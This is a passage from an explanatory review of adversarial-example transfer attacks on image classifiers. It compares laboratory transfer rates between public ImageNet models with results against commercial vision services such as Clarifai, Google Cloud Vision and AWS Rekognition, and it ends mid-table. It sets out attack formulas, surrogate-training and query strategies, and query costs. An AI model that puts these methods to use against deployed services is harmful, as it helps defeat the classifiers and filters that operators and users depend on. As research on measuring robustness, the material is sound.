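# Do transfer rates between public image models predict attacks on deployed vision systems?

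## What a transfer rate measures and what a deployed service changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In images, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. A person still sees the same dog, but the classifier returns another label. Many adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools others that its maker never examined. An attacker who cannot inspect a commercial service can therefore make adversarial examples using similar models that are free to download, which is the usual reason for thinking that deployed vision systems are vulnerable. But researchers mostly measure transfer between public models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Tests on commercial services are needed to find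 out whether the measured rates apply to them.

The attacker uses a surrogate, a model they have full access to, to try to fool a target, the model or service that will receive the finished image. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of this setup, in which the attacker has the surrogate's parameters and gradients but not the target's, and sends the target no queries (images submitted to learn from its answers) while building the image. A white-box attacker, by contrast, has full access to the target itself, and a query attacker repeatedly sends it images and adjusts them based on its answers.

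An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer chosen beforehand, which is much harder on a model the attacker has never seen. Both are limited by a perturbation budget, ε, the largest allowed change to any pixel's colour values. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value change by at most 16, about 6% of the full range. A value of 120 could then end up anywhere from 104 to 136, or from 116 to 124 under the stricter budget of 4/255.

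### Two basic attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and f is the surrogate. The loss L grows as the surrogate's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so these small changes can add up to a large change in the output.

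Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after t steps is x_t, and α is the step size. B_ε(x) is the set of all images within ε of the original, and Π is the projection, which clips any value outside that set back to its edge. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after every step, it follows the surrogate's loss much more closely than a single step can. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than one hundred attacks, lists this loop as I-FGSM and starts it from the unaltered image. PGD is the same loop, but it commonly starts from a random point inside the budget. For a targeted attack, the chosen label replaces y and the step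 is reversed to lower the loss.

### The usual laboratory test

Wang and colleagues run a test close to the standard one in the field. They take 1,000 images in ImageNet's format, each with a known label, and resize them to 224 by 224 pixels. They make one adversarial example from each image using one surrogate model, normally ResNet-50. This is a convolutional network from the public model set (downloadable pretrained models, often called a model zoo). The perturbation budget is 16/255. Untargeted attacks use ten steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks use 300 steps. They then test the finished images on other public models: three more convolutional networks, four vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and relate the patches to each other) and five defended systems. The transfer rate is the share of images that a given target misclassifies.

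These are some of the untargeted results, in percent, with every attack run on the same ResNet-50:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 |
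| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than the simpler FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the pattern exploits peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks lack. Most later attacks are designed to prevent this. MI-FGSM carries momentum from one step to the next, VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from the neighbourhood of the current image, MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high under small shifts, and OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient. With the same images, surrogate and budget, the transfer rate to the transformer ViT ranges from 7.5% to 90.6% depending on the attack, so a transfer rate between two public models is meaningful only when the attack is specified.

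I-FGSM scores 39.7% against the adversarially trained model in the last column but only 7.5% against the undefended ViT, and the next three improvements to the attack barely change the 39.7%. This is surprising because an adversarially trained model has seen correctly labeled adversarial examples during training and should resist them better than an ordinary model. The likely reason is the counting rule. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label on an adversarial example, and their formula does not exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack. *BlackboxBench* (2023), another benchmark, counts an image when the target's prediction changes, whether or not the first prediction was right. A benchmark could also count only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

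An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker sends the same 1,000 adversarial examples to two targets, A and B. Target A classifies 800 of the unaltered images correctly, a clean accuracy of 80%, and the attack turns 240 of those into errors. Of the 200 images that A already misclassified, 130 keep their wrong label, 60 get a different wrong label and 10 are classified correctly by accident. Target B classifies 600 of the unaltered images correctly, a clean accuracy of 60%, and the attack turns 120 of those into errors. Of the other 400, 380 keep their wrong label and 20 get a different wrong label.

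| Rule for success (invented figures) | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, out of all 1,000 images | 43% | 52% |
| Any change of label, out of all 1,000 images | 31% | 14% |
| Right before and wrong after, out of the images read correctly at the start | 30% | 20% |

B resists the attack better than A, but counting wrong labels makes B look easier to attack. An attack that did nothing would still score 20% against A and 40% against B, because the models already mislabel those shares of the clean images. An adversarially trained model with a clean accuracy of about 60% would produce most of the odd column even with no attack.

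### How far the laboratory rate moves

Averages have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, but both means include the score on ResNet-50, which doesn't measure transfer because the attacks were made on that model. Excluding that score lowers the means to 28.7% and 21.7% and widens the gap between them from 2.6 to 7 points.

The ranking of attacks is also unreliable. Several gradient attacks proposed after VMI-FGSM fail to beat it under the same conditions. AI-FGTM, for instance, averages 36.3%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers tested their own new attacks against weak or unsuitable rivals. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) had already raised this complaint and put more than 30 attacks into a common benchmark. Even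 under fair conditions, the order can depend on the target. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the gradient, beats TIM, which shifts it, by 27.5% to 15.3% on ViT. Against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a generative model before classifying it, TIM does better, by 32.3% to 19.9%. This reversal matters more than its size suggests because a deployed service may well alter an image before its classifier receives it.

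Targeted transfer rates are lower and vary more than untargeted ones. The SU attack produces its chosen label every time on ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks but was given a chosen label here, succeeds 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT.

Much of the variation comes from the surrogate, and Brau, Pintor and colleagues built *TransferBench* (NeurIPS 2025) largely to examine it. They study ensemble attacks, which make an adversarial example on several surrogates at once and, in many versions, then send the target a few queries to decide how much weight to give each surrogate. The published attacks they compared had used anywhere from 3 to 20 surrogates, so a difference in success between two attacks could be due to the number of surrogates. *TransferBench* tests the attacks in 17 settings on ImageNet and on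 CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. In some settings the surrogates resemble the target, in others they come from different architecture families, and in others the target is a robust model.

Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the pool of surrogates. Rates were high when the surrogates were similar to the target and sharply lower when they came from mixed families. Reweighting the surrogates after each query never improved on a plain average of them. Trying an image, checking whether it had succeeded and moving on to another attempt worked better. People outside a commercial service don't know how similar its model is to ResNet-50. If similarity between surrogate and target affects the rate this much, a test in which both are ImageNet classifiers from the same model zoo is close to the most favourable case for the attacker.

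Adversarial training makes an even larger difference. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) took 5,000 ImageNet images, cut the budget to 4/255 and counted changed predictions. They ran nine transfer attacks and four attacks that use queries against two copies of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, so a difference in architecture could not explain the results. LGV, a transfer attack that collects several variants of one surrogate by training it further, fooled the ordinary copy on 90.11% of images and the adversarially trained copy on 2.92%. TREMBA, which combines surrogates with queries, went from 89.56% to 3.56%. The best result against the adversarially trained copy was about 16%, from Square, which uses queries but no surrogate. Against Swin-L, the strongest defended model in the study, every transfer attack that used a single ordinary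 surrogate stayed below 1.2%.

The smaller budget explains only part of this. When Djilani and colleagues raised the budget back to 16/255, only three attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time against standard adversarial training, and all three query the target, so none was a pure transfer attack. In the review, attacks as simple as FGSM succeeded about 40% of the time against an adversarially trained model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and images, but it fits the suspicion that many of the review's successes were errors the target would have made without an attack.

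An attacker facing a robust target might use a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found that this raised the success rate against robust targets by 6.42 percentage points on average. Against Swin-L, the success rate of an ensemble attack called BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. But against the ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates did worse by 35.19 points on average. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, which is a plausible explanation. The better surrogate for attacking a commercial service therefore depends on how the operator trained the model, which the attacker seldom knows.

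The evidence on robust surrogates is mixed. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstand a strong white-box attack, and reports no consistent link between that ranking and how well adversarial examples made on them transfer. The correlations for nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. This need not contradict *RobustBlack*, which compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones, because all 68 of these models were defended. Some robustness in a surrogate may affect transfer a good deal, even if slightly more has very little effect.

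*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses the effect of the surrogate to question the standard test. Plain PGD is one of the weakest transfer attacks when it runs on an ordinary ResNet-50, but when it ran on a robust Swin-B, it reached success rates between 68.0% and 95.6% on four targets at 16/255. The test is permissive if an old attack can reach such rates through a change of surrogate, and the paper warns that it can overestimate genuine transferability. The paper adds targeted attacks at the same budget as a control, because it is hard to make a model output a chosen label merely by disturbing the image.

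### One image on its way through a service

All of these numbers come from tests on models stored on the researcher's own disk. Operators build their services differently and rarely describe them in detail, but an uploaded picture goes through some common stages. The picture might be an adversarial photograph of a golden retriever, made on ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

To upload the image, the attacker has to save it as a file. The attack produces fractional pixel values, but the file stores whole numbers, so saving rounds each value by up to half a step. That is small compared with the 16 steps by which the attack may change each value. A laboratory test can avoid this rounding by passing the unrounded values from the surrogate straight to the target.

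**Re-encoding.** The service may compress the image again, often as a JPEG, to save space or put all uploads in one format. JPEG compression discards much of the fine variation within each block of eight by eight pixels, and an adversarial pattern consists largely of fine variation. The standard protocol does not compress the image between attack and target.

Most classifiers accept only one input size, so the service shrinks, stretches or crops the picture to fit. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which can cancel part of an attack. If the attack raised one pixel value by 16 and lowered the next by 16, their average is unchanged. In the laboratory, images are resized before the attack is added, so the pattern reaches the target at its original size.

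**One or more models.** The usual protocol sends the image to a single network that was trained on the same ImageNet data as the surrogate and whose weights stay fixed throughout the experiment. *BlackboxBench* states one assumption behind this protocol, that transfer is to be expected as long as the surrogate and target solve the same task. A deployed service may have been trained on private photographs. It may combine several networks or use a public image encoder (a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers) such as CLIP, and the operator can replace any part at any time. Adding networks does not always improve protection. One target in *RobustBlack* combined a robust model with an ordinary one and ranked second against white-box attacks, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older and simpler defences. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary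 model is the cause, since it resembles the surrogates that attackers use.

**Thresholds.** An ImageNet classifier always returns the highest-scoring of its 1,000 classes. A deployed service can drop every label whose confidence is below a threshold. An attack may then push "golden retriever" below the threshold without raising any other label above it, so the service returns a shorter list or an empty one. Laboratory transfer rates don't account for this outcome, so the evaluator has to decide whether it counts as a success.

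A deployed service returns labels from its own vocabulary, perhaps "dog", "pet" and "grass" together for one image. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack fully succeeds if it changes the label from golden retriever to Labrador retriever. The same adversarial image fails against a service that returns "dog" both before and after the attack. To score the service's output, a researcher needs a label mapping, which is a table showing which of the service's labels count as correct for each class in the test set. The service success rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the service under a stated mapping.

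### Three forms of the question

Asking whether laboratory transfer predicts attacks on services can mean three different things, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

The question can be about level. If an attack has a transfer rate of 60% between public models, is its success rate against the service near 60%, or at least some known fraction of 60%? An operator estimating exposure needs this answer. It is the hardest of the three questions to answer because the level depends on the counting rule and on every stage of the path just described.

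The question can also be about ranking, that is, whether the attack with the higher transfer rate also has the higher success rate against the service. Suppose three attacks score 60%, 40% and 20% in the laboratory and 6%, 4% and 2% against a service. The laboratory rates are ten times too high, but their order is correct, which is enough for a researcher who only wants to pick the strongest attack. The typical rate can also be about right while the order is wrong. For example, a service that processes images the way DiffPure does could move TIM above DIM without changing the typical rate much.

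Finally, the question can be whether an adversarial image that fools a public target model is more likely to fool the service than one that does not. Matching totals are not evidence of this. If 400 of 1,000 images fool the public model and 400 fool the service, the two groups may be identical or have no images in common, and about 160 images would be in both by chance if the results were unrelated. Someone who wants to get one specific picture past a filter, and can test it on downloaded models first, needs this question answered and has little use for the other two. To answer it, a study has to record each image's result on both the public model and the service.

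## The first tests on commercial services, 2016 and 2017

In 2016, two groups of researchers sent adversarial examples to commercial image classifiers, and both reported that most of the images fooled the classifiers. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured success rates of 96.19% on a classifier from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google. They had supplied the training data for both models, so these rates do not measure success against a model whose training data the attacker doesn't know. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, published at the ICLR conference in 2017, attacked Clarifai, a company that sells image classification, without knowing anything about its model or training data.

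### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API trained classifiers on labelled data that customers uploaded, and customers could then send queries to those classifiers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the training images of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, to both services. The resulting classifiers correctly identified 92.17% (Amazon) and 92% (Google) of the MNIST test digits. The researchers then took the role of an attacker who knows nothing about either classifier except the labels it returns.

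They began with 100 digits from the MNIST test set, asked the target to label them and trained a first surrogate on the answers. A model trained on 100 images is poor, so it needs more labelled images, and random ones don't help. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which introduced the method, had tried choosing new queries with random noise, and the resulting surrogates failed to learn. The method instead derives each new image from an old one:

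$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(J_f(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

S_ρ is the surrogate's training set after ρ rounds, and Õ(x) is the label that the target gave to image x. J_f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the surrogate's ten outputs with respect to each pixel, and λ is the step size. If the target labelled an image "3", the formula shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for "3". The attacker sends the shifted image to the target, adds the image and the returned label to the training set, and retrains the surrogate. The surrogate's output changes fastest along these directions, so labels there help most in locating the boundaries between digits.

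Each round doubles the set, from 100 images to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. A refined version adds only 400 images in each round after the third, and so needs 2,000 queries for six rounds. Papernot and colleagues then ran FGSM on the surrogate to turn the 10,000 MNIST test digits into adversarial examples. Their perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost five times the 16/255 of the ImageNet tests. The targets misclassified these shares of the images, in percent:

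| Surrogate | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44 | 84.50 |
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19 | 88.94 |
| Neural network, refined method | 2,000 | 95.68 | 91.57 |
| Logistic regression, refined method | 2,000 | 95.83 | 97.72 |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78 | 97.17 |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43 | 92.05 |

About 8 percentage points of every rate could come from digits that the targets misread anyway, but the attack would still be very strong. Logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixels, did better than a neural network as the surrogate for Amazon at 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues later learned from Amazon's documentation that the service trained a logistic regression. They had already measured transfer between logistic regressions trained on separate parts of MNIST, at the same budget, and found rates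 above 94%. So the laboratory rate predicted the result on Amazon almost exactly, in a case where the surrogate and target shared a task, a source of images and a type of model.

The paper concludes that machine-learning approaches in general are open to such attacks, whatever their structure, but its own laboratory results are less uniform. With a slightly smaller budget, between 0.82% and 38.27% of the adversarial examples fooled a target neural network, depending on the type of surrogate. But in *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, Papernot and colleagues used this method on a neural network they had trained through MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, and 84.24% of their adversarial examples succeeded.

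### Why the Amazon and Google rates say little about other services

The services hid the models' parameters, and in that respect the experiments were properly blinded, as the researchers describe them. The tests show that hiding the parameters is weak protection. But the researchers had fixed almost everything else about the targets, which *Practical Black-Box Attacks* describes as models "created for our own account". Surrogate and target sorted digits into the same ten classes, so the attacks needed no label mapping. The surrogate's first 100 images came from the same collection as the target's training data. The researchers uploaded the digits as tables of pixel values, so the services had no picture files to compress or resize. Papernot and colleagues could also retrain the target. As a defence, they added adversarial examples to Google's training data and trained a new classifier, but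 examples made with a fresh surrogate still fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds.

Google Cloud Vision, the company's own image-labelling product, was a very different target. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a classifier with several thousand labels and no published list of them. The service returned up to ten labels for an image, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. An attacker had neither a complete list of possible labels nor a hundred images known to resemble the training set. The 88.94% result applies to digit classifiers that Google's software built for a customer, and cannot be used to estimate the success rate on Cloud Vision.

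### ImageNet images sent to Clarifai

Liu and colleagues came much closer to the usual picture of an attack on a service, because they made all their adversarial examples on public ImageNet models without querying Clarifai. They used five networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-16) and 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. For targeted attacks, they chose each photograph's target label by hand so that its meaning was far from that of the true label.

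Their main contribution was to attack several surrogates at once. For a targeted attack on k surrogates, they looked for the image x* that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, J_i(x^*)_{y^*}\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x^*)$$

Here J_i(x*)_{y*} is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen label y*, and α_i is that surrogate's weight, which was the same for every surrogate in these experiments. The first term falls as the surrogates' average probability for the chosen label rises. The second term penalises the distance d from the original image, but Liu and colleagues set λ to zero and controlled the distortion through the size and number of steps. They reasoned that an image that fools four networks is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them, and so should be more likely to fool a fifth.

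For the service test, they submitted the 100 originals and four sets of 100 adversarial examples. Two sets were untargeted and two were targeted, and in each pair one set came from VGG-16 alone and the other from all the networks except ResNet-152. These were the same images that they had tested in the laboratory, so the two results can stand side by side:

| Attack and surrogates | Fooled public models outside the surrogate set | Fooled Clarifai |
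|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 78% to 95% | "most" |
| Untargeted, four networks | 100% (ResNet-152) | "most" |
| Targeted, VGG-16 | 1% to 2% | 2% |
| Targeted, four networks | 38% (ResNet-152) | 18% |

The targeted rows count images that received the chosen label or, on Clarifai, a label close to it. Many more of the targeted images misled Clarifai without producing the chosen label. Clarifai returned labels irrelevant to the true content for 57% of the targeted images made using VGG-16 and 76% of those made using four networks.

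Clarifai didn't use ImageNet's classes, so Liu and colleagues judged its answers by reading them, which they call a subjective measure. Some answers were easy to judge, such as "sea seal, ocean, head, sea, cute" for a pug with the target label "sea lion". Others were ambiguous, such as "bird, bright, texture, animal, decoration" for broccoli with the target "hamster". A judge who accepts "animal" as close to "hamster" gets a higher rate than one who doesn't. A label mapping written before the test would have settled such cases.

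The fall from 38% to 18% probably understates the gap. In the laboratory, the target had to rank the exact label first out of 1,000, whereas on Clarifai a related word among several labels could count. If the laboratory test accepts the chosen label anywhere in the top five, its rate on ResNet-152 rises from 38% to 87%. Clarifai's 18% is about half the laboratory rate under the strict rule and about a fifth under the looser one. The gap also depends on which public model is the target. When Liu and colleagues attacked each of five networks using the other four, the targeted rate ranged from 11% on GoogLeNet to 46% on ResNet-50, a range that includes Clarifai's 18%.

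The targeted attack that used four surrogates beat the one that used a single surrogate, both on the public models and on Clarifai. But two attacks make a very small ranking, and the untargeted attacks can't be ranked because Liu and colleagues reported only that "most" of those images fooled Clarifai. They had each image's results on the public models and Clarifai but published only totals and selected examples, so readers can't tell whether the images that fooled ResNet-152 also fooled Clarifai.

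### How much of the gain came from the ensemble

The images made on the ensemble of four networks were also more heavily altered. Liu and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change in pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. It averaged 23.59 for the targeted images from VGG-16 and 30.68 for those from the ensemble. Both are large by later standards, because a budget of 16/255 caps this measure at 16.

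Distortion alone can cause errors. Random noise at a distortion level of 23.59 caused errors on 17% of images for ResNet-152 and 33% for GoogLeNet. At 32.32, the rates were 26% and 55%. Clarifai received no images with random noise. Some of its irrelevant labels, and part of the rise from 57% to 76%, may therefore have come from the amount of distortion rather than from transfer of the attack.

The rise from 2% to 18% is much better evidence that the ensemble helps. Random noise never produced the chosen label on any of the five public models. When Liu and colleagues raised the distortion of single-surrogate images to about 31, the targeted rate on other models stayed at or below 5%.

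Later work supports using several surrogates but weakens the claim that this is necessary. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that transfer kept improving as they added surrogates, and they reported success rates above 90% on proprietary models including GPT-4o. But in the review by Wang and colleagues, L2T usually produced the chosen label on VGG-16 with a single surrogate. The near-zero rates of 2016 were a limit of the attacks then available, and later tests also found that targeted attacks can succeed against cloud services.

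### What queries add

The Clarifai attack was query-free, because each image was complete before it was submitted to the service. The Amazon and Google attacks used queries only to train the surrogate. After 800 queries, the attacker can use the surrogate to produce any number of adversarial examples, and Papernot and colleagues made 10,000. A third kind of attack queries the service for every image, and its success rates are the hardest to compare with a transfer rate.

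In *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) built such an attack, the Dispersed Sampling Attack (DSA), and tested it on four commercial services. DSA adds a little random noise to the original image, picks a surrogate from a pool, attacks that surrogate and sends the resulting image to the target. If the image fools the target, DSA keeps it, tightens the limit on distortion and becomes more likely to pick the same surrogate again. Otherwise it tries another candidate. After a set number of rounds, DSA runs an existing query attack on the best image so far.

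Liu and colleagues looked for one image that fools all the surrogates, which makes sense for an attacker with a single attempt. DSA instead needs an image that fools the target and at least one surrogate, and it uses the target's responses to find out which surrogate is most useful.

Repeated attempts can make a weak attack look strong. If each candidate had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 92% of the time. Real attempts on the same photograph aren't independent, but Shen and colleagues found a similar effect in a laboratory test with three surrogates and an Inception-ResNet-v2 target:

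| Base attack | Success with one attempt | Success within DSA | Average queries in DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.4% | 98.7% | 166.4 |
| I-FGSM | 58.3% | 98.3% | 142.7 |
| FIA | 67.3% | 99.3% | 63.5 |
| NAA | 74.4% | 99.5% | 81.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 76.6% | 99.1% | 91.0 |

With queries, the differences between the attacks nearly disappeared. MI-FGSM led FGSM by 23 points with one attempt, but by only 0.4 points within DSA. A better transfer attack mostly reduced the number of queries needed, though the attack with the highest transfer rate didn't need the fewest.

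Shen and colleagues used 20 image pairs (an original and an image with another label) and allowed up to 1,000 queries per pair. They judged success by the major category that a service returned and ignored the minor ones. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, DSA succeeded on 70% of the images at Amazon's AWS, 85% at Baidu, and 90% at both Microsoft's Azure and Tencent. Each image accounts for five percentage points, so these differences are small. The averages ran from 108 to 335 queries per image, and the highest, at AWS, is mostly due to failed attempts. Six of the 20 attempts there failed, and if each used its full 1,000 queries, the 14 successes needed about 49 queries each.

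Shen and colleagues did not report a query-free attack on the same services, so the gain from queries is known only for their laboratory models. DSA's rates of 70% to 90% do not show that transfer carries over to services, even if they are similar to a transfer rate, because the attacker in these tests could discard dozens of images that failed to transfer before finding one that worked.

Attacks that query the target can also fail. In the same study, an older attack called BiasedBA succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on ImageNet models, with a limit on the overall size of the change rather than on each pixel, but it failed on every image at all four services. It used more than 1,500 queries on average in the laboratory, where the limit was 4,000, while the limit in the services test was 1,000.

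Training a surrogate on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues had done, was also harder on images other than handwritten digits. Shen and colleagues tested two later methods that do this, DaST and DST, on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries. Neither fooled the target on more than 31% of the images at 16/255. FIA, which used a ready-made surrogate trained on different images and none of the target's answers, fooled it on 73% to 93%. Shen and colleagues blame the query limit, though it was five times the number of queries that had been enough for Amazon's digit classifier.

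An attacker can also work without a surrogate model. Ilyas and colleagues sent the target many slightly altered copies of an image and estimated the gradient from the changes in its outputs. Targeted attacks on a public ImageNet model took a median of 11,550 queries per image when it returned all its scores, and 2.7 million when it returned only its top label. They also carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision with an adapted version of this method. Shen and colleagues list prices of $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests for commercial services. At those prices, 2.7 million queries would cost between $810 and $4,050 for one image, and DSA's average of 335 queries at AWS would cost about 50 cents at most.

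## Four cloud platforms tested with 180 attack settings

Liu and colleagues sent 100 photographs to Clarifai and judged the answers by reading them. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022) instead used a written rule to score 36,000 adversarial examples on each of four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun.

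The rates below were measured before the paper appeared in 2022. The operators have changed their services since, so the rates are not a reliable guide to how exposed the same four products are now. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) notes that Google's service had already become more robust to altered images over the previous few years, and *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) reports that operators of such services don't adequately tell developers about changes.

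### Twenty surrogates and nine attacks

Mao and colleagues took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes, which gave 200 originals. To imitate an attacker with limited resources, they trained their surrogates on the same ten classes, with about 500 images per class. They trained 18 ResNets, one for each combination of depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), starting point and training data. Half started from parameters learned on all of ImageNet, so that only the last layer needed retraining, and the other half learned from the ten classes alone. The researchers left the training images unchanged, varied them with rotations, flips and changes of colour, or supplemented them with adversarial examples. A VGG-16 and an Inception-v3 brought the total to 20 surrogates, and nine attacks on each made 180 settings.

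The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 25.5/255, about 60% larger than the usual 16/255. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that people could notice mild noise in the images and describe the experiment as a stress test.

Six of the attacks are related to FGSM or use the budget in a similar way. PGD takes ten steps here, without a random start. RFGSM takes a random step before the gradient step. Step-LLC moves the image once towards the class the surrogate ranks as least likely, and LLC does so repeatedly. UAP combines the perturbations of many images into one pattern and adds it to every photograph. The other three attacks, DeepFool, BLB and CW2, search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate and then stop, so they use far less of the budget. BLB and CW2 are targeted.

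The study's second task was to classify faces as male or female. It used another 200 photographs and only three of the services, because Google did not offer this function.

### Deciding when a list of labels is wrong

Mao and colleagues had to solve two measurement problems. Cloud services can return several labels for one image, and their vocabularies differ from ImageNet's. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS Rekognition returned "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. The ImageNet label is "baseball", so this answer would be marked wrong if only the top label counted, although all three labels are reasonable. A service may also use a broader word than ImageNet, such as "sports", a narrower one, such as "gun" for a weapon, or the same word in another language, as when a Chinese service returns the Chinese word for "microphone".

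The solution is a label mapping combined with a confidence threshold. The service's response P is a set of pairs, each with a label l and a confidence score s. For each ImageNet class c, the mapping M_c lists the service's labels that count as correct, and σ is the threshold for that service. Then

$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{there is a pair } (l,s) \in P \text{ with } s > \sigma \text{ and } l \in M_c$$

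One acceptable label above the threshold is enough, whatever else the service returns. This rule leads to two service success rates for N adversarial examples:

$$\text{misclassification rate} = \frac{\#\{c_o \text{ does not match } P\}}{N}, \qquad \text{matching rate} = \frac{\#\{c_t \text{ matches } P\}}{N}$$

Here c_o is the photograph's original class and c_t is the wrong class that the surrogate gives to the adversarial example. The misclassification rate measures untargeted success and the matching rate measures targeted success. If an answer contains both c_o and c_t, the image counts towards the matching rate but not the misclassification rate.

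Mao and colleagues built a separate mapping for each service by sending it the unaltered photographs and selecting the relevant labels by hand from those it returned. Some of the mappings are generous. In a talk about the study, Mao and colleagues showed that "team sport" and "athlete" counted as correct for a baseball, and "van", "car" and "race car" for an engine.

Suppose a service answers "sports, person" to an adversarial photograph of a baseball, and "sports, machine" to an adversarial photograph of a keyboard that the surrogate reads as a baseball. The score depends entirely on whether the mapping for "baseball" includes "sports":

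| Answer (invented) | "Sports" counts as baseball | "Sports" doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball photograph: "sports, person" | Still correct | Misclassified |
| Keyboard photograph, read as a baseball by the surrogate: "sports, machine" | Matched | Not matched |

A mapping that is too broad therefore lowers the misclassification rate and raises the matching rate, while one that is too narrow does the opposite. Mao and colleagues admit that some of their mappings contain overly broad labels such as "sports", but argue that this did little harm. Most misclassification rates were substantial despite the downward bias, and the matching rates were small despite the upward bias.

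That argument doesn't address mappings that are too narrow. The researchers took the acceptable labels from answers to unaltered photographs, so they would have missed a reasonable label that appeared only after the attack, perhaps "softball". They believe they missed few such labels. But each class supplies 20 of the 200 photographs, so a serious mistake in one class could move a service's rate by up to ten percentage points in every setting.

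The threshold shortens the lists of labels. Mao and colleagues wanted to discard as many low-confidence labels as they could without losing much clean accuracy. They set the threshold at 50% for Google and AWS, which mostly gave high scores to the labels they returned, and at 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which gave low scores to many labels. The threshold also affects what an attack must do to succeed. If an attack lowers the score for "baseball" from 78.9% to 45% on AWS and no other acceptable label remains above 50%, the image counts as misclassified, even if the service never returns a false label. On Aliyun, the same label at 45% would still count as correct.

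### Large differences between the platforms

These are the average rates over all settings with ResNet surrogates, in percent:

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 10.0 |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 2.9 |
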